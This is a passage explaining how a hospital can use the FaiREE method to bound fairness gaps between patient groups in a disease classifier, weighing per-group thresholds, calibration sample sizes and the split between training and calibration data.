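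The hospital can get a much better guarantee if it is allowed to set a separate threshold for each group. If it keeps all 60 cases for calibration and the sample rates match, the inequality that covers every threshold bounds the gap by 0.24. If the hospital also commits in advance to thresholds that detect 90% of the calibration cases in each group, FaiREE's exact calculation puts the chance of a gap above 0.08 at about 4%. Lowering that limit to 0.05 would require roughly 160 cases from group 1.

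Choosing the thresholds' ranks in advance matters because the hospital has too few cases for FaiREE to search among 100 candidate pairs, even with a limit of 0.10.

Keeping all 60 cases for calibration leaves none for training, so the model may be poor at recognizing the disease in group 1. If the hospital trains on 30 and calibrates on 30, the smallest limit it can guarantee rises to about 0.10. A better option is to train on records from other hospitals and keep all 60 local cases for calibration. If the other hospitals' patients differ, the model may be less accurate, but the fairness guarantee still holds.
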